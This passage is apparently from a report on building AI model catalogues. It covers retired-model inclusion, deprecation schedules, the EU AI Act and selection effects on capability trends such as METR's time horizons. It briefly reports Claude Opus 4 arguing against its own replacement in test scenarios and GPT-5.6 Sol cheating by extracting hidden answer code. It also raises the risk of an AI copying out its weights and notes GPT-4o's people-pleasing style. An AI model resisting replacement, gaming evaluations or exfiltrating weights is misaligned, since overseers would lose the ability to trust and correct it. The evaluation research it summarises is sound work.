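The Index's publishers could allow more checking without releasing a ranking. They could list all 367 shortlisted tools alphabetically, without showing which ones they assessed. Biologists could then report missing tools, while someone looking for a dangerous one would learn only that it might be on the list. A few vetted outside experts could see the 57 assessed tools and their scores, independently rate some of them, and publish how often their ratings matched the Index's. The publishers could also write privately to the developers of Red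 tools, who could correct mistakes and restrict access where they still control it.

Anonymous entries, such as "Tool 17, Red in 2025, Amber in 2026", would let outsiders follow changes in the ratings. But each extra fact makes a tool easier to identify. The 57 tools come from 24 countries and eight categories, which makes 192 possible combinations, so the country and category together would often identify a single tool. The publishers would do better to release each rating with only the tool's category, and to report countries only as the total number of tools from each.

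## Deciding whether to include earlier systems

Analysts can follow a model's rating from year to year only if the catalogue still lists the model. A catalogue with a recency cutoff excludes models released before a set date, so it may have dropped the model. Such a cutoff uses release date alone to settle three separate questions: whether people still use a model, whether it could still do harm, and whether analysts need it for comparison.

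Earlier systems often meet some criteria for inclusion but not others. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 2 in July 2025. The public can no longer use or misuse it through Anthropic, but its old test results could show how much later Claude models have improved. An obscure open-weight model that predicts how viruses mutate may have few users and no value as a baseline, but it could help someone plan an attack for as long as copies exist. A bank's customer-service chatbot might run for years on a model that is neither dangerous nor interesting to researchers, but a fault in that model would still affect the bank's customers.

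### How long models stay in use

Developers decide when to withdraw the models they host. The table gives examples from OpenAI's and Anthropic's schedules as of mid-November 2026, with time counted from the date in each version's name.

| Model | Date of version | End of standard access | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-4o (older of two versions) | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
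| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

A model's age is a poor guide to whether people can still use it. One version of GPT-4o is a year older than GPT-5 but will remain available for about a month longer. In mid-November 2026, a catalogue limited to models released in the past year would exclude GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5, although developers could still build on all three. It would also exclude Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, which Anthropic was still recommending as a replacement for Haiku 3.

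A model can remain in use after its developer retires it. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates, and Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service have their own. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown. A catalogue should therefore record which service withdrew a model and when, because "retired" alone could mislead readers.

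Companies that build on a model may drop it before its developer retires it. *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, a notice from the data company Snowflake, set 1 May as the last day for Claude Opus 4 in several Snowflake products, six weeks before Anthropic retired the model. The same notice covers two OpenAI models with open weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can still run. Other companies keep a model until its developer retires it. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, from the automation service Make, warned customers that workflows using Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail after that date. The notices show that businesses could still be using year-old models, but neither gives the number of customers affected.

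A developer can also withdraw a model from one product and keep it in another. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February but remain available through OpenAI's API. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That can still be many people, since 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000.

For products, compilers also have to decide which date the cutoff applies to. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of their 30 agents were released or received major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. ChatGPT was released in 2022, so a cutoff of January 2024 based on first release would exclude it, no matter how new its agent features were. The date of the last major update is a better choice for products, but the release date is enough for a fixed version of a model.

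### Arguments for a cutoff

Limited staff time is the most practical reason for a cutoff. Staufer and colleagues chose to cover fewer systems than the 2024 edition of their index and study each in more depth. They expected the most widely deployed agents to have the greatest effect. But they narrowed the list using criteria for autonomy, impact and practicality, and had no rule about release dates. Limited staff time is a good reason not to research 45 facts about every old product, but it hardly justifies leaving old products out entirely, because a short record of a retired model rarely needs updating.

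Another argument against including retired models is that nobody outside the company can test them, so their entries can't be improved. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies. For example, in fictional test scenarios before its release, Claude Opus 4 behaved in worrying ways when it had no other means of avoiding replacement. Since June 2026, outsiders have had no standard way to repeat those tests on Anthropic's own platforms.

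A result recorded before a model is retired remains valid, and it becomes more valuable once nobody can produce another. Compilers should therefore test a model during the notice period, which is at least 60 days for Anthropic's public models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but compilers shouldn't count on getting that long, because it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. They can check for new shutdown dates automatically, because OpenAI's list of models has a machine-readable field for them.

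Old models may also score so close to zero on current benchmarks that the results reveal little about their capabilities. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a model with a capability of 100 should score about 0.03% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a sharpness of 0.2, and a model with a capability of 110 should score about 0.25%. In 1,000 attempts, the first would succeed about zero times and the second two or three times, which is too few to rank them reliably.

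This is a reason to choose tests with a range of difficulty. UK AISI groups its hacking tasks into four levels from novice to expert, so a weak model can fail all the expert tasks and still get a useful score on the novice ones. Scores near zero also help show how much newer models have improved, but they don't distinguish the old models from one another.

Finally, findings about an old model's safety may not apply to newer designs. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past their safeguards for certain malicious requests. Some findings do recur, however. UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, as earlier models had. Evaluators can therefore use old findings to decide what to test in a new model, but they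 still need to run the tests.

### What developers keep after retirement

A retired model may still exist even if nobody outside the company can use it. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company. The promise also covers models that Anthropic deploys for significant internal use from then on. Anthropic says it can't keep every model available because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights is much cheaper and keeps it possible to restore access later.

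Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process under these commitments. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, by request, through its API. Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally, so researchers can probably still run new tests on a model from early 2024. Anthropic hasn't promised the same access to other retired models.

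Other developers may preserve less than Anthropic does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that the commitment went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies. OpenAI's deprecation policy sets notice periods but does not commit the company to keeping weights. Compilers should plan as though they will lose access to a model for good.

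Keeping weights also carries a risk. *On model weight preservation* considers a case where Anthropic has to quickly shut down a model that turns out to have dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons. It argues that if the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. This objection applies to a few extreme cases and is no reason to delete ordinary models. But a catalogue should distinguish between "weights deleted", "weights kept by the developer" and "unknown", because a model that nobody can use today could still matter to someone studying theft.

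### Arguments for covering earlier models

The most obvious reason to list old models is that nobody can recall open weights, but how much risk an old model poses depends on what else is available. If a newer open model can do everything an older one can and is as easy to run, someone planning harm would presumably choose the newer one, so removing the older one would make little difference. This is a good argument against listing every open model ever released.

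A newer model doesn't make an older one obsolete if the older one has some advantage for misuse. The older model may run on cheaper hardware, have weaker safeguards or do a specialised task that no newer model does. It may also be part of tools that people already know how to use. UK AISI's data on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, suggest how much such tools can matter. Even the strongest new model with basic tools has historically not matched the previous generation's best agent, which had better supporting software. That agent's advantage was largest in late 2024 and has since narrowed. A compiler should therefore consider the tools around both models before treating the older one as obsolete.

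Another reason to include old models is that some products still depend on them. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index use models from the same three families, so a flaw in one version could affect several products, and analysts need to know which ones still use that version. Some flaws are also worse in the older model. GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style, and some users became deeply attached to it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users objected. Anyone studying emotional dependence on chatbots would have wanted it in the catalogue, even though OpenAI had more capable models by then.

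The strongest argument for including earlier systems is that they provide a baseline. UK AISI found that success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Without the earlier result, the later one would be compatible with rapid progress or with none. Success rates on UK AISI's self-replication tests also rose, from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A government that saw only the 60% would know that models had many of the relevant skills, but not that they had acquired most of them within about two years.

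A short catalogue is enough for these comparisons. One leading model for each half-year, or about four models from late 2023 to mid-2025, would reproduce most of the line in UK AISI's best-to-date charts. The models also need results from the same tests. Four models with comparable results would be more useful here than a list of 50 old models with names, dates and developers' own scores. UK AISI has studied more than 30 systems, and some of its results cover models from 2022. It began evaluating frontier systems in November 2023, so it must have tested the 2022 models after newer ones were available.

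Old results also depend on the tools testers gave the model, and only access to the old model can correct for this. UK AISI found that, in late 2024, the best outside software for using tools and dividing up tasks raised average success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over the best model with a basic setup. If testers gave a 2023 model basic tools and a 2025 model better ones, part of the measured progress would come from the tools. Running the 2023 model again with the 2025 tools would separate the effect of the tools from that of the model. Once the developer has shut the model down, testers can do this only if the developer has kept the weights and is willing to provide access.

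### Older models under the EU AI Act

Another reason to keep models from before August 2025 is that the EU AI Act does not exempt them. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but Article 111 gives companies that had already placed a model on the market until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU changed other parts of Article 111 in 2026 but kept this deadline. The amending regulation replaces the paragraph on high-risk systems and adds one on systems that generate synthetic content (Council of the EU, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation was published on 24 July, with entry into force three days later. Article 111 treats older high-risk systems more leniently than general-purpose models. With some exceptions, such as systems for public authorities, the rules for high-risk systems apply to them only if their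 design is significantly changed after the relevant date.

The cutoff for general-purpose models depends on when a company first made the model available in the EU. A model released in the United States in July 2025 but in Europe only that September would not qualify for the delay. A catalogue that records only one worldwide release date per model could therefore put this one in the wrong group.

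Later versions are harder to classify. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the European Commission treats changes the original company makes to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's life cycle. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) extend the later deadline to an older model's whole life cycle. A version released in 2026 could therefore have until August 2027 to comply if it is a development of a model already on the market before August 2025. To check this, compilers need to know which training run the version came from, which developers often don't disclose.

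The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The law firm Clifford Chance concludes that the rules seem to apply to significant changes made since 2 August 2025, even if the original model is older. The company that modified the model would then have to document its changes while the original developer still had time to comply. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the firm expects questions about how this will work in practice.

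Compliance could also produce new information about old models. Companies and developers of free and open-source models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission doesn't require companies to retrain old models, or make them unlearn data, where this is impossible, where information about the training data is missing or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Companies must disclose and justify such gaps. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the final guidelines are clearer than the draft about companies' obligations for these models.

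The deadline may come too late for many hosted models. OpenAI plans to shut down o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by mid-January 2027, more than six months before the deadline. Anthropic has already ended standard access on its own platforms to all Claude models released before August 2025. It's unclear how much a company would have to publish about a model it no longer offers. The rule will probably matter more for open-weight models, models still available through partners and newer versions of old models. A catalogue that keeps entries for these models can add the summaries when companies publish them.

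### Covering more models with the same effort

The AI Agent Index has 45 fields for each of 30 products, or 1,350 in total. A team able to fill that many could instead cover 110 products, almost four times as many, by filling 45 fields for 20 of them and five for each of the other 90.

This assumes that every field takes the same effort and that adding a product takes no effort beyond filling in its fields. In practice, someone has to find each product, check whether it qualifies and locate its documents. If that takes as long as filling in three fields, the original 30 products take as much work as 1,440 fields. Twenty full entries would take 960, leaving 480 for 60 short entries at eight each. The two-level catalogue would have 80 products, still far more than 30.

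The short fields may take less time than average to fill in, which would allow more entries. A release date takes minutes to find, whereas a search for safety information can take a long time and find nothing. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and impact. Older products may be even worse documented because companies take down or rewrite their web pages.

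Recording all seven fields described earlier would reduce the number of short entries from 90 to 64. Compilers could limit each entry to five fields by leaving out safeguards and test configuration and keeping the version, release date, access, source and reason for inclusion. Readers could not then use the short entries to answer questions about safeguards or test configuration.

| Question | 30 full entries | 20 full and 90 short entries |
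|---|---|---|
| How do leading products handle safety? | Yes, for 30 products | Yes, but only for 20 |
| Which older products can people still use? | Only if they are among the 30 | Yes, if the team keeps the access field up to date |
| How has the number of products grown? | Poorly, because the list is short | Better, if the team searches every period equally well |
| Have capabilities improved? | Only among products with comparable test results | Not with five fields; possibly with seven |
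| Has safety disclosure improved? | Only with comparable earlier editions | No, because the short entries have no safety fields |

The two-level design gives less certainty about current products. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of their 30 agents had agent-specific safety evaluations. Each product accounts for 3.3 percentage points of such a share in a group of 30, and five points in a group of 20. Thirty full entries are therefore better for a catalogue that mainly compares current safety practices. The two-level design suits people who need to know what is still in circulation, or who want to find older products that deserve closer study.

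Compilers could make the short entries more useful by replacing one field with, for example, whether the developer published any safety evaluation. This would show whether publishing evaluations had become more common, but not whether the evaluations were good. Compilers could instead give two of the 20 full entries to older products chosen as baselines. In either case, they should keep the definition the same between editions. The inclusion criteria and fields both changed in the 2025 index, which Staufer and colleagues call a revision rather than a repeat of the 2024 edition. They still see similar gaps in safety transparency in both editions, but measuring change precisely would require the same fields for comparable products.

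Short entries can also become full ones later if the compilers save the documents. Staufer and colleagues archived every web source linked in their index. A researcher in 2028 could use such copies to fill in many of the other 40 fields for a product that no longer exists, but could not run tests that the compilers had missed.

### Exceptions and an archive

A workable rule is to list models from the past 24 months and keep an older one if it meets at least one of three conditions:

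- **Use:** the developer still runs it for customers, or a product in the catalogue depends on it.
- **Risk:** people can still obtain it, it meets one of the catalogue's grounds for safety relevance, and no newer model that is equally easy to obtain poses the same danger.
- **Comparison:** the compilers have chosen it as a baseline, for example because it was the best model of its half-year and has results on tests still in use.

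Most models in the table of retired models were available for less than two years, so the two-year rule would need few exceptions for models still in use. In mid-November 2026, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o would be 27 months old, but the compilers would keep it because OpenAI still ran it. They would probably remove Llama 2-70B, from 2023, because newer open models are more capable, unless a listed product used it or they wanted a baseline for open weights. They would keep an old virus model for as long as people could download it if it had a hazardous ability that no newer public model shared.

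When a model meets none of the conditions, compilers should move it to an archive and keep everything they have recorded about it, since cutting a full entry down to five fields would save no work. The archived record should keep its identifier, so that links and earlier studies still work, and state when and why it was moved. Downloads of the data should include archived models by default, with a column for their status. Users interested in current models can filter out the archived ones, but users studying trends might not notice if they were missing. The start date of the data also affects measured trends.

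Compilers may have to move an archived model back to the main list. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after withdrawing it, and Anthropic hopes eventually to make past models publicly available again. Someone could also leak a closed model's weights or find a new way to misuse an old open model. Checking the access field for 90 archived models each year would mean reviewing 90 fields, about 7% of the index's original 1,350. Between checks, compilers can rely on corrections from readers and on developers' announcements.

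The most urgent work comes between the announcement of a model's shutdown date and its move to the archive. In that time, the compilers should run any tests they expect to need as a baseline, record the settings, and save the system card and other documents. Keeping a sample of the model's full answers is also worthwhile, because later researchers can score them again by a different standard. If the compilers can't test every model in time, they should give priority to formerly leading models and those with a documented safety problem, and can skip ordinary models with a close successor.

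## Checking how selection affects measured trends

Two analysts can measure different rates of progress from the same test scores if they include different models. This is a selection effect, a pattern caused by the rule for choosing entries and not by the models themselves. Analysts can often detect one by changing the rule and recalculating the trend.

### An example with eight invented models

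Suppose that each year for four years, developers release a leading model and a small one that runs on cheap hardware. The table gives their scores on a test of a dangerous skill.

| Year | Leading model | Small model | Average of both | Average of scores of at least 15 | Highest score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | No models | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 26 | 40 | 40 |
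| 4 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Growth per year | 2.00 times | 1.59 times | 1.88 times | 1.58 times, from year 2 | 2.00 times |

The average of both models grows more slowly than the best score because it includes the small models, which improve more slowly.

If the compilers include only models that score at least 15, the small models of years 2 and 3 don't qualify, so the average for those years is just the leader's score. In year 4, the small model qualifies with a score of 20, which lowers the average from 80 to 50. Measured growth falls to a factor of 1.58 a year, although no model's score has changed. Without the cutoff, the average grows by a factor of 1.89 a year from year 2, so the later start doesn't explain the fall.

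A relative threshold can cause the opposite error. Suppose the compilers admit only models that score at least a third as high as the year's leader. The small models qualify in the first two years but not in the last two, so the yearly averages are 7.5, 14, 40 and 80. The average grows 2.2 times a year, faster than the scores of either the leading models or the small ones.

The last column is a record series, a trend line drawn only through models that beat all earlier ones. It doubles every year under all these rules because no small model sets a record. A record series therefore measures the best available capability well, but it doesn't show how a typical model is changing. It also depends on very few entries. Without the leading model of year 4, the record would stay at 40.

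### How the start date changes METR's trend

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR runs each model on a set of mostly software tasks and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the model's expected chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1 should complete half of all one-hour tasks and a third of all two-hour tasks.

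In January, METR (2026) released new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. The table shows the horizon's doubling time for trend lines starting in different years.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

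The start date greatly affects forecasts. If the best model has a horizon of one hour today, the trend since 2019 predicts 3.6 hours in a year, while the trend since 2024 predicts 17 hours.

METR's trend is close to a series of record-setting models. Of the 33 models with old estimates, METR re-estimated 14, and it counts 11 of these as state of the art. It left out some models because they were no longer publicly available or needed different software to use the tools, and others because they were far from the frontier at release and unlikely to change the trend. METR didn't re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the new tasks' trend starting in 2019 uses the old values for these models.

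A later start date cuts the doubling time by more than half. If the horizon had grown at a constant rate since 2019, changing the start date would change the doubling time only by chance. The doubling time also falls when measured on the old tasks, so the new tasks didn't create the pattern, although the two sets share many tasks and aren't independent evidence. A real acceleration is therefore a plausible explanation.

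However, starting in 2024 probably exaggerates it. METR's estimates for the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, so the horizon barely grew in those eight months. A trend from 2024 starts just after this flat period, which a trend from 2023 includes. A line through the five models from 2025 with new estimates in METR's comparison table, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4.5, gives a doubling time of about 118 days. Five models are too few for a precise figure, but this suggests growth was faster than the long-run rate and slower than the 2024 trend implies.

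Fitting each year separately can also give different answers. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. METR later estimated 109 days for 2024 and 2025 together, using the old tasks, which is shorter than either year's figure. The difference may be due to models released in late 2025 or to a jump between the two years, which separate fits would miss.

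### Testing for a real acceleration

A good way to test the trends is to use each one to predict the next leading model's result before that result is available. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later, when the predicted horizon was about 6.9 hours on the 2019 trend and 9.4 hours on the 2024 trend. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which fits the faster 2024 trend better.

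But that result depends on which tasks METR counts. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available. Most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40% to 7.2 hours, close to the prediction from the slower trend. At a doubling time of 88.6 days, that fall equals about 65 days of progress. The model had done especially well on a few public tasks about optimising AI software. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

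Testing one model isn't enough to answer the question, because METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Analysts should repeat the test with each new leading model and record their predictions. They should also look for the same acceleration in a measure based on different tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If both measures showed it, a quirk of METR's tasks would be a less likely explanation.

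### Later changes to METR's figures

The January figures contained a small error, which METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its software had penalised high values of β, which made every fitted curve too flat. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so progress looked slightly faster than it was. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours before the correction and 12 after, a fall of 17%.

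An error of this size has little effect on a long trend. A doubling time of 88.6 days gives 7.9 doublings over 700 days, and cutting the last model's horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. If an analyst drew the line through only the first and last models, the doubling time would rise to about 92 days. That increase is much smaller than the difference between starting the trend in 2023 and starting it in 2024.

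According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 2026 tasks. METR added that warning on 8 May, together with an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Once the leading models reach this limit, the trend could appear to level off even if they are still improving.

METR also says that readers shouldn't treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the staff to test every release. It names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. Compilers who copy METR's figures should mark these models "not measured", since a missing estimate doesn't mean that a model failed to set a record.

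Sometimes even a tested model has no clear result. In June, METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon but found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. Compilers need a rule for such cases before they see the scores. Otherwise, they could count cheating runs as successes or failures depending on which trend they prefer.

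On 20 November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

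The new tasks should help with the 16-hour limit, but they also change what METR measures. Analysts shouldn't add November's values to January's trend unless some models have results on both sets of tasks. METR (2026) had already published a warning in January from one of the main researchers behind the time horizon, who said many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

### Adding unreleased models to a trend

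Two estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated show how selecting models by access affects measured trends. In the system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that scores on its own index of benchmark results were rising 1.7 times as fast as before. METR used the same index and estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to including new models that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

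The two estimates are consistent, since 1.7 is well within METR's interval. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 23 months, compared with about 20 months at 1.7 times. Each figure can be correct for its own set of models. A catalogue of public models is right to use the lower figure if its readers want to know what people outside the company can use.

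In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could claim that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways, including with public models only and with Opus models only. A version with both a jump at Mythos and a faster rate afterwards fitted the data quite well. The later rate was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the acceleration began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview. dprkay made these calculations informally, with an AI model's help. Both results fall between no acceleration and METR's estimate. Analysts may therefore find less acceleration if they allow for a jump as well as a change in rate.

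Dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and guessed that they are checkpoints of the same models. If so, some training runs appear twice in the graph, which gives those dates extra weight. The versions' scores differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

The measured acceleration also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. METR used March 2024 to October 2025, and it acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A faster baseline would make the acceleration smaller. Outsiders can redraw the graph, but they can't check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

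### Why Concordia AI's highest scores cannot fall

Concordia AI chooses models for its monitoring platform by developer. The 15 developers it covered at launch included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. This rule leaves out a dangerous model from any developer not on the list. Concordia AI also needs a rule for how many models to test from each developer, because a developer with ten models in the sample has more chances to set a record than one with two.

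The one-year rises in the platform's 2025 report, such as 31% in cyber offence and 50% in loss of control, are changes in the highest score to date. This cumulative maximum can't fall when safer models appear. Suppose three developers each have a model that scores 40. A year later, one releases a model that scores 60 and the other two release models that score 20. The cumulative maximum rises by 50%, while the average score of the newest models falls by 17%.

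Something similar may have happened in Concordia's data. Concordia found that DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then less risky in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, while GPT and Claude models had consistently low scores in all four areas. In loss of control, the fourth area, it singled out Grok for its sharp increase. That one family could account for much of the 50% rise, so the figure is poor evidence that a typical model became 50% riskier.

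A cumulative maximum also tends to rise because the catalogue contains more models. Suppose developers release five models every quarter, with risk scores that vary randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the first five scores will average about 62. By the end of the year, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 69. The maximum has risen by about 11%, although the later models are no riskier on average than the earlier ones. This effect might explain part of Concordia's 17% rise in chemical risk, but it would be hard to explain a 50% rise this way unless the scores varied much more.

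The choice of tests also affects the measured trend. In the same year, the top score rose by 66% on a test of exploiting software flaws, by 60% on CyBench and by 28% on WMDP-Cyber, a test of knowledge about cyberattacks. An index that gave more weight to WMDP-Cyber would probably show slower growth in risk.

There is still a good argument for using the maximum, because a dangerous model with open weights stays in circulation after its developer releases a safer one. The argument is weaker for models that developers have withdrawn. The most useful report would give the cumulative maximum for models people can still obtain, along with the highest and median scores among models released in each quarter. The quarterly figures can fall, so they would show whether new models were getting safer.

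Anyone who wants to extend the trend with Concordia's 2026 editions should first check whether the editions have models in common and whether Concordia used the same tests to score those models in each edition. If a model's weights and safeguards stayed the same but its risk score changed between editions, the method or random variation caused the change.

### Uneven coverage of different periods

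Epoch AI's database goes back to 1950, but its compilers have searched some periods much more thoroughly than others. In June 2026, Epoch AI counted 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 after. (The other 24 of the 3,545 entries may have no usable date.) That is fewer than four models a year in the first 60 years and about 200 a year since. Researchers undoubtedly train more models now, but this more than 50-fold difference is not a reliable measure of the increase, because the early entries come mainly from textbooks and reviews, which leave out most of the models that people built at the time.

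Such gaps affect averages and records differently. Textbooks tend to mention successful models, so the average early entry is probably better than the average early model was. This makes the average appear to improve too slowly afterwards. Records can instead appear to grow too fast, because the first entry in any catalogue is automatically a record. In the invented example, suppose a catalogue starts in year 2 but its compilers know only the small model from that year. The record then goes from 8 to 40 to 80, growing by a factor of 3.2 a year instead of 2.

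Ratios within a period are often more reliable than counts. For 2010 to 2018, Epoch AI lists 131 language models and 152 vision models based on deep learning, and describes its coverage as fair. Since 2018, it lists 1,801 language models and 536 vision models. The number of language models per vision model has risen from about 0.9 to 3.4. If the compilers missed the same share of both kinds in the earlier period, the first ratio is correct even though both counts are too low. The comparison is unreliable if they searched more thoroughly for one kind than for the other.

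Compilers can estimate how many models the database is missing without searching 60 years of literature. They could pick three early years at random, go through the proceedings of the main conferences and count the qualifying models that aren't in the database. If adding these models tripled the number of entries for those years, the database would be a poor measure of how the number of models has grown since 1950. If the additions didn't change the highest training compute, the trend in record compute would be more trustworthy than the trend in the number of models.

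Approximate dates cause a smaller problem. Under Epoch AI's older manual, the *Epoch Database Guide*, staff enter 1 July if they know only the year of a model's release, and the 15th if they know only the month. A trend that starts in August could therefore exclude a model released that November but recorded as 1 July. For old models, analysts should start trends at the beginning of a year.

### When a catalogue changes its rules

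Epoch AI has raised its citation threshold for notable models from 1,000 to 5,000, although one of its pages still listed the old figure in July 2026. An analyst who compared downloads of the notable models from before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new rule for a change in AI research.

The training cost test makes the comparison harder still. Under the older guide, a model could qualify as notable through a benchmark record, citations, historical relevance or significant use, but not through its cost. The higher citation cutoff removes academic models that few people use, and the cost test adds expensive commercial ones, so both changes shift the list towards models with more training compute.

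Suppose ten models qualify in one year under the old rule. Six are academic models that each took 10^20 FLOP to train and have 2,000 citations, and four are popular commercial models that each took 10^24 FLOP. The median is 10^20 FLOP. With a cutoff of 5,000 citations, the six academic models no longer qualify, and the median becomes 10,000 times as high, at 10^24 FLOP, even though no new model has appeared.

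The AI Agent Index had 67 systems in its 2024 edition and 30 in its 2025 edition. Staufer and colleagues link a lower response rate from developers to the 2025 edition's narrower selection rule. This is plausible because some kinds of developer may reply more often than others. For example, an index might have 60 systems, half from small developers and half from large companies. If half of the small developers and a tenth of the large companies reply, the response rate is 30%. If the next edition covers only the 30 systems from large companies, and those companies reply as often as before, the index's response rate falls to 10%.

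To measure a real change, the team would need to compare developers that appear in both editions. This removes the effect of selection, but the result applies only to those developers, which are probably larger and better established than the rest.

Compilers can do the same with trends. METR changed both its tasks and its list of models in January, so either could explain why the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Its comparison table gives old and new estimates for seven models. Fitting a line to these seven gives a doubling time of about 174 days with the old estimates and 138 with the new ones. This 21% fall matches the one in METR's own figures, so the new estimates probably explain most of the change and the different list of models explains little.

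METR also tested whether its new evaluation software affected its estimates by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The estimated horizons changed by different amounts and in both directions. For example, o3's fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the change in its estimates. Other compilers could also test one change at a time on a few models before they switch to a new method.

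### A procedure for checking a trend

Before calculating anything, the compilers should save a dated copy of the catalogue, including archived models and the reason for each inclusion. Otherwise, someone who repeats the analysis a month later may get a different answer because citation counts have risen or the compilers have added models. Epoch AI's older guide describes an automatic backup on the first day of each month, which would be enough if users could download the copies.

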